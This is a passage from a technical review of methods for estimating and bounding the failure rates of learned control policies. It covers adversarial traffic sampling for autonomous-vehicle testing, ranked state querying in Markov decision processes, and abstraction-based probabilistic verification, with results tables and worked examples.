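A product like this can become enormous or tiny over a long run, just as the factor α^H does when a tester reuses runs from an old policy. Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting nearly all the cars drive naturally nearly all the time, since each natural step contributes a factor of one. At selected moments, the most critical car makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability the network has learned.

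The network's reward comes straight from the variance. Call the sampler in training π and the one that collects the data b. A run without a crash earns zero, and a run with a crash earns −W_π W_b. Averaged over the runs that b produces, the size of this penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[f\,W_\pi W_b\big]=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2f(x)}{q_\pi(x)}$$

This is the sum in the variance formula, so maximising the reward minimises the variance of the crash-rate estimate.

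Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal. "Dense" learning discards the steps at which no crash is likely in the next second or so and links the rest. In a simpler task, making the vehicle crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned from the remaining data but not from the full set.

The test's accuracy also depends on how the training data are collected. When the sampler learned only from its own runs, the test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues show that the best sampler for collecting data favours manoeuvres the trained sampler would rarely choose, picking each roughly in inverse proportion to how often the trained sampler would pick it. As a compromise, they collected the data with a fixed, general-purpose sampler, and the test no longer underestimated the crash rate.

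The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% interval whose half-width is 30% of the estimate.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

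Under the usual normal approximation, an interval of the same width at δ = 0.001 would take about four times as many tests in every row. The counts also leave out the simulated driving used to train the traffic. That training can be reused, since the same traffic was still about 1,000 times as efficient as natural traffic in tests of a different simulated vehicle.

For the 400 m highway, Feng and colleagues compared the weighted estimate with the crash rate in 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the two agreed. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, those natural runs contained only about 37 crashes. The benchmark is therefore uncertain by about 27% at 90% confidence, so the comparison could reveal only a large bias in the weighted estimate.

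On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that a simulator fed to its software. Nobody could drive 25 million runs on the tracks to check the result. The figure of 156 depends on an estimated variance, which is misleadingly small when a sampler misses a type of failure. The agreement in simulation is the main reason to trust that figure. The crash rate also covers only the conditions in the driving data. Feng and colleagues vary the traffic and the road layout but leave other factors, such as weather, for future work.

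*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later used dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method among the evidence that learned methods can actively expose a vehicle's failures.

### Why finding failures gives no bound

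The 571 failures found in the runway tests show how well the search worked, but they don't measure how often failures occur. Turning such a count into a failure rate requires the probability with which the search picked each input. Many search methods have no such probability because they mutate earlier failures or follow a rule of thumb.

A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Suppose that each situation always has the same outcome and that the tester knows how likely each one is in deployment. The situations that failed have total probability m_f, and those that passed have total probability m_s. Without further assumptions, all that follows is

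$$m_f\ \le\ V\ \le\ 1-m_s$$

If the search has found failures with a total probability of 0.2% and safe situations with a total probability of 5%, the violation probability lies between 0.2% and 95%. Finding more failures raises the lower bound, but only finding more safe situations reduces the upper bound, and a search for failures isn't designed to cover many of those. With continuous variables, any finite set of tests has total probability zero, so the bounds are 0% and 100%.

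Lowering the upper end therefore requires a way to draw conclusions about untested situations. Random sampling does this by making the tested runs representative. The alternative is to use a model of the environment that shows which untested decisions could do harm.

### Testing the decisions that can change the outcome

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, assume a finite Markov decision process with known transition probabilities. The only unknown is what the policy does in each state. The policy must be deterministic, so a single query in a state reveals its decision there for good. Each round has four steps:

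1. For every state, compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy consistent with the answers so far could have. These are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.
2. Classify a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the required level and as unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls short. All other states remain undetermined. Stop if the two estimates are close enough in every state.
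3. Rank the states by how much a single decision can change the optimistic estimate.
4. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states, remove the actions it doesn't take from the model, and start again.

In symbols, the rank of a state is

$$\operatorname{rank}(s)=\max_{a,a'}\big(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\big)$$

where e_opt(s, a) is the best safety probability still possible after taking action a in state s.

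Suppose a robot at A can turn left to safety or right to B. At B it can turn left to safety or right into lava. A starts with rank zero, because a robot that turns right there can still turn left at B. B has rank one, so the algorithm queries B first. If the policy turns left at B, both states are safe whatever it does at A, so the algorithm never needs to query A. If it turns right at B, the rank of A rises to one and the algorithm queries A next. Queries therefore spread backwards from a hazard only as far as the policy's mistakes require.

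The algorithm removes only actions that the real policy doesn't take, so the real policy is always among those still under consideration, and its safety probability lies between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Removing actions can only lower the optimistic estimate or raise the pessimistic one. Once the algorithm has queried every state, only one policy is left and the estimates are equal, so the process must end.

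Sampling can usually end much earlier. If every state has rank zero, the optimistic estimate stays the same on average from one step to the next under any remaining policy. The estimate is zero in unsafe states and at most one elsewhere, so a run from a state with estimate e stays safe with probability at least e. Even the worst remaining policy then achieves the optimistic value, so the gap has closed. So as long as there is a gap, some state has a positive rank and is worth querying.

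Pranger and colleagues compared this with two kinds of random testing. One used the same model and bounds but queried states at random, and the other ran the policy from random states and recorded failures. On a slippery grid with 196 states, the ranked method classified every state after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Random querying with the same model needed almost 196 queries on average. The random runs identified only a few failing states and certified none. Much of the advantage over random runs therefore comes from the model, and the ranking removes most of the queries that random selection would still need.

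This is close to the experiment missing from Prashant and Easwaran's study, because the policy is frozen and the undetermined region still shrinks, in this case until it disappears. The grid results also suggest that training from varied starting points may produce safer policies, though they cover only one policy of each kind. The policy with the unsafe states had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained for the same number of steps from starts all over the grid, was safe wherever safety was possible, and a single round of queries was enough to prove it.

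On a drone task with 25,517 states and a required safety probability of 95%, ranking reduced the total time from 1,793 to 269 seconds in the lightest wind, but only from 4,016 to 2,422 seconds in the strongest. In the strongest wind, the method found 775 states from which the tested policy missed the safety requirement but a better policy could have met it. Random runs with a budget of 50,000 queries produced an average of 1,120 failed tests for the same policy. The counts of states and failed tests aren't comparable, because some tests may have started from states where no policy could meet the requirement.

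A skiing game with about 2.2 million states was too large to test without a shortcut. The tester groups similar high-ranked states into clusters, tests 20% of each cluster, and treats the whole cluster as safe if no tested state fails. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it loses the guarantee. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random misses it 80% of the time.

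Without clustering, the guarantee has no δ because it doesn't depend on sampling. But it applies only to the model, and the real environment may have different transition probabilities. The method also requires deterministic policies, which excludes many policies trained with PPO.

### Splitting an abstract model where it is loose

Continuous states can't be queried one by one, so Bacci and Parker (2022) group them into regions in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method allows policies with random actions. It requires the network's weights and a model of the environment, and they assume that the policy's choices are the only source of randomness.

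For each region, an optimisation program computes the range of probabilities with which the policy takes each action. Suppose a car under cruise control brakes with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on where it is in the region. The safety calculation must use the worst value in that range, which makes the upper bound on the failure probability too high. If the range is wider than a chosen limit, the method samples 1,000 states in the region, finds the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and splits the region there. The samples affect only where the region is split, so the bound remains valid even if an unlucky sample wastes time.

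For the same cruise control policy, lowering the limit on the range from 0.5 to 0.33 reduced the upper bound on the probability of a collision from 17% to 4.0%. The number of regions rose from 3,981 to 11,334, and the running time rose from 64 minutes to 176. Using octagons instead of rectangles reduced the upper bounds to 12% and 3.1% and took less time. All these bounds cover only seven time steps, about the longest horizon that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Without a lower bound, it isn't clear how much of the 4.0% is real danger and how much comes from the grouping.

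This method splits a region wherever the policy's behaviour varies, even if no failure could follow. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) refine their abstract model only where it predicts a failure that may not be real. Their method handles random transitions and runs of any length, but it requires a deterministic policy and whole-number state variables.

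The algorithm begins with two groups of states, unsafe ones and all others. The highest failure probability in this model is an upper bound on the real system's failure probability. The algorithm then takes the model's most probable paths to failure and uses a logical solver to check whether the real policy could follow all of them from the same start state. If it could, their combined probability is a lower bound. If not, the paths appear only because the model groups together states that behave differently, so the algorithm splits those groups and recalculates.

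Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of planning tasks and policies, with a limit of 12 hours each. In 16 cases, the interval narrowed to at most five percentage points. For example, it took about two hours to establish that one block-stacking policy had a worst-case failure probability between 17% and 19%. But in ten of those 16 cases, the policy failed at least 95% of the time from its worst start, so the lower bound alone nearly closed the interval. In ten of the other 16, the interval was still 10–100% when time or memory ran out.
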